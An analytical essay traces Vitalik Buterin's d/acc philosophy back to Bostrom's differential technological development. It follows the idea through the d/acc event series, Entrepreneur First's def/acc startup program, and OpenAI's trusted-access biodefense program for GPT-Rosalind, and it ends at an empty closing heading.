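# The influence and spread of Vitalik Buterin's d/acc (defensive acceleration)

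## What d/acc says and how it relates to Bostrom's earlier principle

d/acc is a philosophy of technology that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in an essay of November 27, 2023. Its advice is to speed up technologies that protect people, and to prefer those that do not concentrate power. The "acc" stands for acceleration. The "d" stands for several words at once, of which "defensive" matters most. Other people have since taken up the phrase or something close to it. Organizers have held d/acc days, one-day programs of talks that usually accompany an Ethereum conference. The startup investor Entrepreneur First has run a program on "def/acc", Matt Clifford's label for defensive acceleration, which means deliberately speeding up technologies that protect against harm. Writers on AI safety have argued about whether the idea is enough. Working out how much of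 this goes back to Buterin is harder than it looks, because the central thought is at least two decades older than his essay.

### The 2023 essay

Buterin was nineteen when he created Ethereum, according to Fortune (2023). Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep in common so that no single company has to run it. By 2023 he had readers well outside cryptocurrency. He wrote *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay of about 10,000 words, in response to the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published the month before. Andreessen called for renewed enthusiasm about technology, and for markets as the means of building it. Buterin was also responding to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible.

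Buterin agrees with much of this. He thinks delay does great harm, citing the slow approval of malaria vaccines as one example, and arguments for slowing technology down make him uneasy. But he disagrees about the direction technology should take, because some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others and the pursuit of profit will not lead people to choose them. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to restore it.

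AI worries Buterin more than any other technology, partly because it might kill everyone and partly because surveillance and automation might let a handful of people rule a country permanently. But he also distrusts the usual remedy of putting a trusted body in charge. In nine social media polls, he asked his followers whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or let one group have it to itself with a ten-year head start. Delay won every poll, seven of them by at least two to one. The result is weaker than it sounds because, as Nielsen (2023) objected in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, people who follow Buterin tend to want alternatives to state-run money, so their dislike of central control is unsurprising.

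Buterin gives the "d" four meanings. Defense means favoring technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack. Decentralization means spreading power and control over a technology among many people instead of a few companies or governments. Democracy covers tools that help a community make decisions together, such as pol.is, software that finds points of agreement between groups that disagree. Differential means choosing which technologies to push instead of pushing them all.

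A claim about the offense-defense balance connects these. The balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend against that attack. Buterin thinks free and democratic government does better where defense is easy. His main example is Switzerland, where the cantons (provinces) hold much of the power, voters settle major questions by referendum, and many locals do not know who the president is. He attributes the country's survival to clever politics and mountains. His opposite example is the open Eurasian steppe. In a January 2025 follow-up, *d/acc: one year later*, he explained more plainly that where defense is hard, the likely result is a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

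He has a second argument, less picturesque and to my mind of more use, which comes from

Buterin drew a lesson from Gitcoin Grants, a scheme for funding shared projects in the Ethereum world. He had proposed letting donors pay a dollar to take money away from a project they thought harmful, and lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that communities are bad at deciding together whom to punish, which is why even democratic organizations tend to leave such decisions to a central board. Good defenses reduce the number of these decisions. If vaccines arrive quickly, nobody has to go after people who spread a disease. If users have good tools for blocking and for spotting scams, they have less reason to fight over censorship.

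The Swiss example is weaker evidence, because Buterin lists free places with good natural defenses but does not look for well-defended tyrannies. He knows that they exist, since in 2025 he wrote that he wanted defense as in Switzerland, not as in the castles of feudal lords. Castles are defensive technology too, and they served the lords who owned them. Defense alone does not bring democracy, so decentralization has to be a separate requirement.

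Buterin sorts defenses into four kinds. He divides physical defenses into large-scale and microscopic, and digital defenses by whether reasonable people readily agree on who the attacker is.

Physical defense mostly means infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, and his example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the war. For biological defense he cites Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental cryptocurrency windfall in 2021. Balvi pays for research on airborne disease, including ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, and requires the projects to be open source. Cyber defense includes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people prove, for example, that they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are. For information defense he favors Community Notes, the Twitter feature that shows readers the corrections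 that users across the political spectrum approve of, rather than the most popular ones.

Some of these fit loosely. Buterin admits that he is shoehorning when he classes tools for reaching consensus as "defense". Starlink is an odd example for a philosophy of decentralization because a single company owns it.

### Bostrom's principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the central point 21 years earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He surveyed dangers that could cause human extinction or permanently cripple humanity's potential, and asked what anyone could do about them. He did not expect bans to work well. If a technology has large commercial potential, somebody will probably build it, and with some technologies, such as tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach of the ban could wipe out humanity. But people can influence how fast various technologies arrive, and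 perhaps in what order.

Bostrom called the resulting policy differential technological development. It aims to hold back dangerous technologies and bring beneficial ones into use sooner, above all the ones that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology it means having defenses in place before many independent powers can attack. *Differential progress*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the proposal as an alternative to slowing down technology as a whole.

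In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom again called for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones. He based the principle on a conjecture that, unless research effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. If so, people cannot block a technology forever, and the remaining question is when it should be developed.

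Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), a group of five mostly at Oxford, developed the idea in *Differential technology development* for researchers and policymakers who were new to it. They took climate policy as their model, because promoting low-emission technology already changes the order in which technologies mature. They would delay technologies that raise risk and bring forward technologies that lower it, including substitutes. A solar panel, for example, does the same job as a coal plant with less harm, but doesn't defend anyone against the plant. In the post announcing the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues credited the concept to *Superintelligence*, although Bostrom had coined the term twelve years before that book.

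### What Buterin took and what he changed

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin traces the core of d/acc to differential technology development, an idea from the literature of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good. He tells effective altruists that d/acc is "a re-branding" of their idea, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He does not name Bostrom, but he recommends the 2022 Oxford paper by Sandbrink and colleagues as a good exposition, and that paper links his essay to Bostrom's principle. Whether Buterin had Bostrom's own texts in mind in 2023 is an open question.

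Without that acknowledgment, the similarity between d/acc and Bostrom's principle would be weak evidence of influence, because people can arrive at the idea without reading Bostrom. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare among threatened cities to make aggression impractical. The Mohists' ideal of social order was authoritarian, as Sandberg notes, so people can favor defense without sharing Buterin's politics.

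Bostrom and Buterin agree that technologies affect one another's dangers and that people can and should steer which ones come first. They differ most visibly over slowing down. Bostrom's principle calls for slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. Buterin writes that offense-favoring technologies "should be discouraged" and wonders whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research might be popular, but he offers no plan for either. In *d/acc: one year later*, replying to critics who expect such AI within a few years, he conceded that the first essay had no specific strategy to "slow down the bad" beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He then made policy proposals. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a forum essay on related ideas, also describes Buterin's version as a spin on Bostrom's that puts more weight on speeding up defense than on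 slowing down offense.

The other large difference is over who should hold the technology. In 2002 Bostrom considered an advance that helps attackers and defenders equally to be neutral, unless "countries we identify as responsible" made it, in which case he welcomed the lead it gave them. He listed surveillance among the technologies most worth promoting, because it would make rules easier to enforce, and he wanted powerful nations to keep preemptive force in reserve. He also favored peace, international cooperation and traditions that help democracies prosper, but his scheme relies on somebody responsible being in charge. Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without that assumption. He asks whether e/acc's enthusiasm for American weapons means betting everything on the American government's present and future morals, and the same question applies to Bostrom's "responsible" countries.

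Bostrom and Buterin started with very different views even on superintelligence. In 2002 Bostrom thought it was desirable to get superintelligence early, since it could help with the other risks and humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. Buterin prefers AI that extends human thinking, first through better tools and later through brain-computer interfaces, to AI that acts independently. In the terms of the 2022 paper, such AI is closer to a substitute than to a defense.

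Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, published his notes on the essay on November 29, 2023, two days after it appeared. He described it as a "thoughtful articulation of what it means to take differential technology development seriously", placing d/acc in that older tradition. He liked the essay but had doubts that apply to the whole tradition.

One objection is that it is hard to sort defensive technologies from offensive ones. Countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive, and a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that does not make the vaccine a weapon. Buterin had anticipated this objection and compared "defense" to "freedom", a word that stays useful though people argue about exactly what it covers. That is a fair reply for a philosophy, but it is less help to a funder who has to decide on a particular project. Nielsen also asked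 who would pay. Safety is in part a public good, meaning that its benefits reach people who never paid for it, so markets supply too little of it. The makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and Buterin did not specify how to change the market so that protective work earns more.

Nielsen worried most about what he calls recipes for ruin: technologies that are easy to make, able to threaten civilization, and impossible to govern once people know how to make them. He found d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, the world is what Bostrom calls a vulnerable one, and d/acc is a good start that doesn't address how to avoid learning the recipes. Speeding up defense does not help against a threat that has no workable defense. The only option left is the half of Bostrom's principle that d/acc omits, delaying dangerous technologies.

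### Telling influence from resemblance

In 2025 Buterin explained d/acc by removing one part at a time and looking at what was left.

Without defense, d/acc would be a decentralized form of e/acc. Buterin notes that some people who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE". He grants that their approach may prevent a dictatorship by whichever group they fear, but where attack is easy, he expects either catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never gives up power.

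Without decentralization, d/acc would amount to safety through central control. Buterin's extreme example is a scenario in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. He quotes it from Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* without naming Bostrom. He adds that central control is a spectrum, and that closed-source biotechnology that resists public scrutiny is a milder form of it. He objects that the center is often the source of the danger, giving the example that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

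Without acceleration, d/acc would be an attempt to slow technology or economic growth in general. Buterin accepts that slowing has sometimes worked, as with limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. He does not think it can work forever, because whoever cheats gets ahead and delay does too much harm.

Readers can apply the same exercise to anyone who adopts the idea by asking which of the three they kept. This measures how close their view is to Buterin's, not its merit. Since control comes in degrees, they will often have kept only some of it.

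The best evidence that an adopter got the idea from Buterin is that the adopter credits him. Using the phrase without crediting anyone is weaker evidence. The term "d/acc", with its slash, is unusual enough that it probably leads back to him by some route, but anyone familiar with e/acc might have put together the two ordinary words "defensive acceleration". A similar idea in different words is almost no evidence of Buterin's influence, because similar ideas had already appeared in Bostrom, the Oxford paper and the Mohists.

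A third party's statement that an idea came from Buterin is weaker evidence of his influence than the same statement from someone who adopted the idea. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, for example, attributes "def/acc" to Buterin, though the label is Clifford's. Even an adopter who credits Buterin may have taken only the name from him. Buterin wrote that the first large d/acc event, in the fall of 2024, made people who had worked on these technologies for years more aware of one another. A vaccine researcher among them may owe him a label and an audience, but would have been working on vaccines anyway.

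## The d/acc events, from Bangkok to Buenos Aires and after

The first big gathering under the name was d/acc Discovery Day, held in Bangkok on November 14, 2024, during Ethereum's main conference, Devcon 7. Four more d/acc days followed within about a year, in Berkeley, Taipei, Singapore and Buenos Aires. Buterin led the series. It is less clear whether it has led people from separate fields to care about one another's work, as he says it has, and whether it could continue without him.

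### Bangkok

Buterin organized the day with Vincent Weisser, who works on decentralized AI, and two people listed only as Tim and Juan in Devcon's announcement, *d/acc Discovery Day*. They chose six themes besides d/acc in general: crypto as security technology, public epistemics (tools that help the public work out what is true), biodefense, neurotechnology and longevity, physical resilience, and decentralized AI. They hoped to "inspire actionable outcomes and potential projects".

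The Ethereum Foundation (2024) promoted the day as one of Devcon's community-led sessions, small events that outside experts organized. It had its own room and was open to anyone with a Devcon ticket, so most of the audience had come to Bangkok for Ethereum.

Devcon scheduled 36 sessions in that room, 32 of them for 15 minutes or less. Buterin (2024) opened with *The d/acc Vision*, a 10-minute talk on progress and protection, and the economist Eli Dourado spoke for 20 minutes on the political economy of d/acc. Six short talks on brains and aging came next, including one on whole brain emulation (reproducing a brain's workings on a computer) and one that offered a technical plan to "solve aging".

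The rest of the morning covered identity and knowledge. Several speakers discussed proof of personhood, ways to show that an online account belongs to a real, unique person. Remco Bloemen presented Worldcoin's method, which uses biometrics. Jay Baxter spoke on Community Notes, and the economist Robin Hanson spoke on futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and let betting markets pick the policies.

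Biodefense and medicine filled the two hours after lunch. Buterin began with his ideas for a biosafety strategy. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist, spoke about the problem with leaving laboratory outbreaks to scientists, and the epidemiologist Raina MacIntyre argued that unnatural pandemics are an existential threat. Other speakers covered open-source testing, clean indoor air, vaccines that outsiders can verify, and the link between viruses and chronic illness. Mary Lou Jepsen, of the medical device company Openwater, described a new way to make such devices.

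The last part of the program covered secure hardware, cryptography, scam reporting in Thailand and decentralized AI. Although resilient infrastructure is one of the four kinds of defense in Buterin's first essay, physical resilience got 20 minutes, compared with 125 for biodefense and medicine. Those 20 minutes were two short talks of equal length near the end, one on how crypto had helped Ukraine and one on surviving global catastrophes.

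Neurotechnology and longevity, by contrast, are not obviously defense. Buterin explained why he included them seven weeks later, in *d/acc*. He admitted that his 2023 remarks on brain-computer interfaces had felt disconnected from the argument about defense, and he added a "survive vs thrive" dimension to the scheme. He argued that the science behind surviving and thriving is often the same. For example, virus that lingers in the body may explain Long Covid, and if it also causes Alzheimer's disease, clearing it could matter for aging. Cheap imaging tools might help treat tiny blood clots and also be useful in brain-computer interfaces. Amy Proal and Jepsen had spoken in Bangkok on closely related work, so Buterin may have expanded the theory to fit the event's program.

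Buterin, Hanson and Dourado (2024), in *d/acc closing panel*, finished the day with a half-hour discussion.

### Whether the fields met

Buterin was delighted with the result. He wrote that d/acc had brought together people from very different fields and got them "to actually be interested in each other's work". He contrasted their interest with his own boredom at the long operas he had to watch at school, which he knew he was supposed to appreciate. He thought the event's success at building a coalition was enough to show the value of the idea.

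The program supports the first half of this. Of the 36 sessions, 15 were about disease, medicine, aging or the brain, including two hours on pandemics, which is probably rare at an Ethereum conference. A few more sessions had speakers from outside crypto, such as Hanson and Dourado, so roughly half the day came from outside the field.

It is unclear whether the speakers took an interest in one another. The organizers grouped the talks by field, and none of the day's three panels included a biologist. One panel was about proof of personhood, one was about prediction markets, and the last put Buterin with two economists. Any mixing must have happened in the audience or the corridors, and the only account of it comes from Buterin, who had organized the event and named the philosophy. The event received little outside attention. Etherscan, which runs a search tool for Ethereum transactions, mentioned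 the day in its conference roundup as an example of the community-led sessions.

Some of the biologists might also have found Buterin without d/acc. His Balvi fund was already paying for work close to theirs on clean air, pathogen detection and open-source vaccines.

Still, nine of the Bangkok speakers, including Buterin, were on the program in Berkeley four months later. The others included Proal, Jepsen, the vaccine developer Soham Sankaran, and Tom Cirrito, who builds devices that detect germs in the air. Their return suggests they found the Bangkok event worthwhile, though the chance to meet Buterin and other wealthy technologists could also explain it.

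The only detailed account by an audience member, Chen's *the d/acc conference was great*, also seems to describe the Berkeley event. Chen does not name the venue, but mentions plans for Saturday, March 15, and describes exhibits and talks that match the Berkeley agenda. Chen attended for manifold.love, a matchmaking project, and spent much of the afternoon on hardware. People in the lobby were showing equipment for making computer chips at home and a machine that passively detects Covid. Chen used a beam microscope to etch valleys into a microchip, and met someone with an open-source laser lithography machine.

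Openwater's talk impressed Chen most. The company's open-source device uses infrared light and ultrasound to image the brain, and can also destroy tissue inside it. According to Chen, Openwater had treated cancer in mice and depression in 20 people, and hoped to speed up medicine by turning it into a software problem. This is a listener's summary of a company's talk, and 20 patients is a small sample. But Chen, who had no professional stake in medical devices or chips, was excited about both, which is the reaction Buterin described.

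### From Berkeley to Buenos Aires

Session counts from the published agendas show how the series changed. The Taipei agenda mostly lists speakers' names without titles, so that row is based on their employers.

| Place | Date | Host conference | Sessions | On health or the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok | November 14, 2024 | Devcon 7 | 36 | 15 |
| Berkeley | March 13, 2025 | ETHSF week | 31 | 10 |
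| Taipei | 2025, after Berkeley | ETHTaipei | 20 | 1 |
| Singapore | September 30, 2025 | none named | 22 | 4 |
| Buenos Aires | November 19, 2025 | Devconnect | 28 | 4 |

The second event was at the University of California, Berkeley, though later organizers call it ETHSF, after a week of Ethereum events around San Francisco. ETHSF's *&lt;d/acc day&gt; @ UC Berkeley* lists Berkeley RDI, a university group that works on decentralized AI and blockchains, as co-host and includes "expanding the movement and forging alliances" as an aim. The agenda, published in cryptoevents.global's *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley*, kept most of Bangkok's themes. Colin Megill presented pol.is, Buterin discussed responsible AI with the computer scientist Dawn Song, and there were open-source humanoid robots. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, called his talk "d/acc: The first 150 years", implying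 that the idea existed long before Buterin named it.

The Taipei event focused much more on politics and media. The program from d/acc Day, the group that organizes the series, lists Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador-at-large, as speaking soon after Buterin. Most of the other speakers with listed affiliations came from civic technology, publishing, research or Ethereum. The only speaker from a medical company was the head of Openwater in Taiwan.

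The Singapore event had the most local program and probably the least crypto. According to the d/acc Day agenda, speakers at the ArtScience Museum included people from GovTech, the government's technology agency, and AI Singapore, a national research program. Others came from a fact-checking service, an urban farming company and a workshop that 3D-prints devices for disabled people. A Panasonic engineer talked about detecting deepfakes, and Cirrito was there again with his portable pathogen detector.

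In Buenos Aires the organizers returned to an Ethereum audience. The day was part of Devconnect, a week of separate Ethereum events, and visitors needed a Devconnect ticket. Devconnect listed several other gatherings on the same date, including a startup competition and a day on encryption. According to the d/acc Day program, the morning was almost all about secure chips and cryptography, with a speaker from ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The afternoon covered Long Covid, clean air, food waste and farming, and included a talk on innovation in Bhutan. Buterin moderated a panel on why it is hard to build hardware in the open.

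Most of these projects are open-source, local or hard for one company to control, but it is less clear what regenerative farming or a humanoid robot defends anyone against. Buterin might say that local food makes a town harder to starve, but that reasoning would also cover nearly any useful local business. He might also say that robots anyone can inspect are safer than robots one company controls, but that is an argument for decentralization. The organizers of the later events kept d/acc's emphasis on decentralization and applied the defense criterion loosely.

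The organizers also changed their description slightly. For the Berkeley, Taipei and Singapore days, they wrote that Buterin's vision prioritizes "decentralization, defense, and democracy". For Buenos Aires, they put defense first and replaced democracy with "democratized access". Access to a tool is different from a say in how a community uses it, though a talk on finding common ground at scale kept some of the earlier emphasis on democracy. This is only one line of publicity, so I would not make much of the change.

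The organizers had wanted the events to lead to projects, but the later event pages do not list any grant, company or joint project that began at an earlier d/acc day. This is only weak evidence that nothing followed, because event pages are advertisements and collaborations can take years to produce anything.

The most promising candidate is uCritAir, an air-quality device. In Singapore a hardware maker, M Pang, presented it alone. Seven weeks later in Buenos Aires, the program listed a hardware firm, Entropic Engineering, alongside Justin Glibert of 0xPARC, a cryptography research group. That looks like the sort of crossing between fields Buterin had in mind, but Glibert was already a regular at Ethereum conferences, and the two sides could easily have met without d/acc. Rohan Dixit is another possibility. In Berkeley he proposed "a d/acc model to fund trials" for neglected diseases, and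 in Buenos Aires he spoke for Long Covid Labs on speeding up a cure. He at least applied the d/acc label to a funding scheme, which is more than most speakers seem to have done.

Buterin is the only person on all five programs. He spoke first or nearly first at each event, and the organizers billed each of the four later days as "led by" him. Openwater also took part in all five, through three different speakers. Four of the events accompanied Ethereum conferences, and the speakers at the exception, in Singapore, included Aya Miyaguchi of the Ethereum Foundation. By the end, someone else, who goes by sudo, had taken over as host, which is a sign of independence, but the venue, audience and main attraction still came from Buterin's circle.

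### After Buenos Aires

There is no known record of a d/acc day in 2026, either at Devcon 8 in Mumbai (November 3 to 6) or elsewhere. Buterin was in Mumbai, and Devcon lists him among its highlighted speakers. None of the nine tracks Devcon announced beforehand has d/acc in its name, though individual talks may have used the term.

D/acc's subject matter did better than its name. In *RFP-14*, a call for suggestions, Devcon's organizers asked for speakers from other communities and said that no connection to Ethereum was required. Their wish list for the "Futures Worth Building" track included longevity, clean air, community laboratories, open hardware, local energy and food. Nearly all of these topics would have suited a d/acc day, but the list did not include the term. Perhaps the main conference had absorbed the topics and no longer needed a separate day for them.

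Buterin had also begun promoting another term. On March 3, 2026, as Blockchain Commons reported, he posted a manifesto on "sanctuary technologies", and ten days later the Ethereum Foundation made the term official in a 38-page mandate. Devcon 8 then offered a ticket discount for a "Sanctuary Tech Builder". Buterin still used d/acc in other settings, including a conversation with Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc, which Frontier Tower's *e/acc & d/acc* advertised in San Francisco. But the d/acc event series depends on his attention, which makes it vulnerable when he promotes something else.

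Others have borrowed the label on a small scale without Buterin's involvement. At Devcon 7, the day after the Bangkok event, Tuzun (2024), in *d/acc-eth*, narrowed it to defending a single blockchain, Ethereum, against threats to its existence, and discussed why that needs a new organization. Another speaker at the conference played on the name by making "the case for cute/acc".

The clearest self-organized event is a salon that two community groups, Invisible Garden and Valley of the Commons, planned with co-host Rashmi V Abbigeri for the run-up to Devcon in Mumbai. Their *d/acc Salon* names Buterin as the source of the philosophy and keeps all its main parts, including the call for defensive, democratic and decentralized tools and the warning against concentrating control in a few hands. The hosts wanted to build on the energy of Devcon and turn these ideas into priorities and practical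 projects for India. Twenty-four people had signed up.

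## Entrepreneur First's startup program and OpenAI's biodefense program

Matt Clifford, a British investor and government adviser, was one of the first people outside Ethereum to act on Buterin's essay. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, which pays people to spend a few months finding a business partner and an idea, and then invests in some of their companies. On May 20, 2024, six months after the essay, *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced a program for founders of defensive companies. Two years later, OpenAI used the words "defensive acceleration" for a quite different program, in which it decides who may use a powerful biology model.

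### The spear and the shield

Clifford had been reading Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario* and wondered how to prevent such a war. He thought people could either "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating a dangerous technology, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defenses. He called the second option def/acc and applied it to pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and nuclear war.

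Without rejecting regulation, he argued that better defensive technology is "close to a free lunch" whatever someone thinks of regulation or popular movements. That makes def/acc easy to agree with, because nobody has to give anything up.

Clifford's nuclear example is awkward. He joked that Jacobsen's book would end happily after a few pages if missile defense were better, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses, partly because a country that can stop the other side's missiles has less to fear from starting a war. Vaccines and clean air do not have this problem. Whether a defense has no downside depends on what it is and who holds it, and Buterin's commitment to decentralization is meant to address who holds it.

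Clifford had spent the previous year working for government. He advised the UK on creating its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, and then co-led the negotiations for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Def/acc was his answer to what he could do in the private sector when he returned to Entrepreneur First.

Clifford was open about where the idea came from. He recommended Buterin's essay and one by Nielsen, and quoted Buterin at length, which leaves little doubt about Buterin's influence. However, he chose to quote Buterin's case for choosing deliberately which technologies to develop. Bostrom could have written nearly all of that passage, which contains nothing about spreading power.

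Decentralization is faint in the rest of the announcement too. Clifford put five questions to would-be founders, about

- making a world with millions or billions of capable AI agents go well
- the tools governments will need against terrorists with much stronger cyber weapons
- preserving a shared sense of reality in a hostile information environment
- preserving or amplifying human agency when AI is powerful
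- preventing, detecting or mitigating another pandemic, natural or engineered.

The third and fourth are close to Buterin's interests, and Clifford even suggested "Community notes for everything" as a possible answer to the third. The second assumes that governments are the defenders. Clifford kept the defense and acceleration parts of d/acc but left decentralization to the founders. He did not warn against concentrating power or ask founders to make their technology open.

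### Money, advisers and recruits

Participants received a stipend for 12 weeks of living expenses while they looked for a co-founder and an idea. In return, Entrepreneur First could choose to invest at the end. If it did, it paid $125,000 for 8% of the company's shares, which values the company at about $1.56 million. It invested another $125,000 under a SAFE, a contract in which the investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next raises money. The SAFE had a "most favored nation" clause, which entitled Entrepreneur First to any better terms the company later gave another investor on a similar contract. Teams then spent 12 more weeks, in San Francisco if they chose, preparing to raise money from other investors.

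These were the investor's usual terms. The def/acc program stood out because Clifford ran it himself, advised every team, and admitted a very small number of existing companies. He also had well-known helpers. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, joined him for the launch event in London. The others were Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; Kate Bingham, who had chaired Britain's Vaccine Taskforce; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Jason Matheny, who ran the research institute RAND; and Patrick Vallance, the British government's former chief scientist. They had run large organizations or advised governments, and none of them came from Ethereum.

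Buterin helped recruit for Clifford's program, at least indirectly. In 2024, the careers organization 80,000 Hours interviewed him about d/acc for its podcast, and the host, Rob Wiblin, introduced the episode with an advertisement for the program. Wiblin said that Buterin's essay had inspired the program and that Entrepreneur First had extended the deadline for listeners who wanted to apply. 80,000 Hours came out of effective altruism, so the advertisement reached an audience that already knew the older idea of differential technology development.

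Microsoft, the autumn cohort's cloud partner, explained defensive acceleration in words close to Clifford's but did not mention Buterin. It did say that the startups would help preserve "democratic values and open institutions", which is nearer to Buterin's politics than most of Clifford's announcement. Microsoft offered them up to $350,000 each in cloud computing credits, potentially more than Entrepreneur First's own investment. It described its partnership as exclusive, so the startups would be building their defenses on one large company's computers.

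### What became of the companies

Entrepreneur First has not published an easy-to-find list of the cohort's companies. In *Hacking away at p doom*, Prince and Josh wrote that the cohort "created companies building defensive technologies", but they did not name any. They were in a position to know because they were interns at Entrepreneur First the following year.

Three of the new companies that Entrepreneur First presented to investors in April 2025 could plausibly have come from Clifford's def/acc program. Admission to the program closed in September 2024, and two 12-week periods would have brought a company to the following spring. HelmGuard AI sold cybersecurity and had trials under way at financial firms. Parakeet Security protected AI systems that talk to people by voice. Mutable Tactics, which makes software for robots that work together, had beaten 75 teams to win a Danish-Ukrainian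 competition for stopping drones. Entrepreneur First did not label any of the three def/acc, and it presented them alongside companies making video advertisements and talking toys, so the event evidently covered more than Clifford's program.

Asymmetric Security may also have been part of the def/acc cohort, though Entrepreneur First's page on the company does not connect the two. According to Entrepreneur First, Alexis Carlier and Zainab Ali Majid founded it in 2025 to investigate attacks on company email, using AI to charge half as much as other firms. SecurityWeek later reported that it had raised new money to hire engineers and investigators and planned to take on ransomware and attacks by foreign states. Carlier told SecurityWeek that the company exists to "accelerate AI cyberdefense", which describes def/acc without naming it. He had also led AI security programs at RAND, Matheny's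 institute.

If these companies are typical, they bear on Nielsen's question about who would pay for defense. Banks already buy cybersecurity, and armies already buy protection from drones. Clifford had also asked for pandemic detection. The closest match among the companies presented in April 2025 is ChronosDx, which was developing a chip that detects disease in under 20 minutes, but its founders pitched the chip as a general diagnostic tool. An investor who needs companies to grow very large will tend to find protection that customers already want, which leaves out much of what Buterin pays for through Balvi. There is no confirmed list of the cohort, though, so this is a guess based on a handful of possible members.

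There is no known second cohort, although Microsoft had invited people to register interest in future ones. On his website, Clifford writes that he ran the program "in 2024" and does not mention another. He says it was for founders whose companies "make a future with powerful AI go well", a narrower aim than the one he announced, and does not mention pandemics, nuclear war or Buterin. The program was promoted on the basis of Clifford's personal attention, so it would be hard to repeat without him. He was the prime minister's adviser on AI until the summer of 2025 and now leads international affairs at Anthropic, while remaining Entrepreneur First's non-executive chair.

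The theme continued in smaller events, including a 12-hour AI security hackathon that Prince and Josh organized with BlueDot Impact, an AI safety organization. More than 160 people registered, and the organizers limited attendance to about 30. A dozen teams had to build something that improved AI safety and could also become a large business. Clifford gave the opening talk, but the interns had begun without Entrepreneur First's permission, and BlueDot provided most of the money. This suggests that by then the firm was not strongly committed to the theme as an institution.

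The label soon reappeared elsewhere. *def/acc hackathon* (2025) describes an event held in London on November 21–23 with funding from Halcyon Futures, which supports people working on AI resilience. The organizers expected more than 70 participants in London and over 1,000 worldwide. Prince and Josh had promised a second hackathon for November 22, so this may have been the same event or a larger one that absorbed it. The organizers said the work was urgent because a biology student with some computing power and Kimi, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could now explore dangerous pathogen designs.

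### GPT-Rosalind and the vetted defenders

OpenAI has the same worry, so it controls who can use GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and medicine that it introduced in April 2026. The next month, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced two steps "to advance defensive acceleration in biology". OpenAI would sponsor access for outside developers who build tools against pandemics and biological attacks, and open the model to selected American and allied government bodies that work on public health or biodefense.

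Developers anywhere can apply to the first track, whether they work at a university, a nonprofit, a company or a government-linked body. They must show that they are qualified and that their project has a clear public benefit. OpenAI gives accepted developers sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind and helps them launch their product. Its interests include modeling how a disease spreads, detecting outbreaks early, and screening.

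The first partner it described on this track, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, works on the last of these. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialized companies, and a malicious customer might order the pieces of a dangerous virus. Fourth Eon's software is meant to predict what a sequence would do, so that it can catch new designs that don't resemble anything on a list of known threats.

On the government side, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combines AI with supercomputer simulation and laboratory tests to design possible drugs and vaccines. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to add GPT-Rosalind to a system that screens mutant enzymes, to develop treatments and study new biological threats. OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to cut vaccine development for a new epidemic to 100 days. The coalition had an immediate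 use for it because an Ebola strain with no licensed vaccine was then spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*).

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, published on June 4, 2026, sets out the rules more fully. Trusted access means that a developer gives a powerful model only to users it has vetted. To qualify, an institution needs a suitable mission, expertise and internal controls. OpenAI monitors use as it thinks appropriate and can narrow or withdraw access when circumstances change. Government teams work on defined projects with named users, and experts check what the model produces. Nobody may use the model for what a US executive order defines as dangerous gain-of-function research, which is work that makes a pathogen more harmful.

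Trusted access is the first of five actions in the plan. The others are developing drugs and vaccines faster, detecting outbreaks earlier, improving diagnosis and response, and measuring whether these efforts help. Much of the list would have suited the biodefense session in Bangkok. OpenAI includes clean-air technology and better masks, which Buterin has promoted for years. It adds that biodefense needs hospitals, factories and public-health agencies as well as technology.

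That last point had practical importance in 2026. Buntz reported that President Trump's budget request would cut $356 million from the federal office for health emergencies and end its program for preparing hospitals, though the request spared drug and vaccine work. Trump had also just postponed an order that would have set up a government review of the most powerful AI models before release. Buntz therefore saw OpenAI as "setting its own terms" for early government access.

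### A phrase without an author

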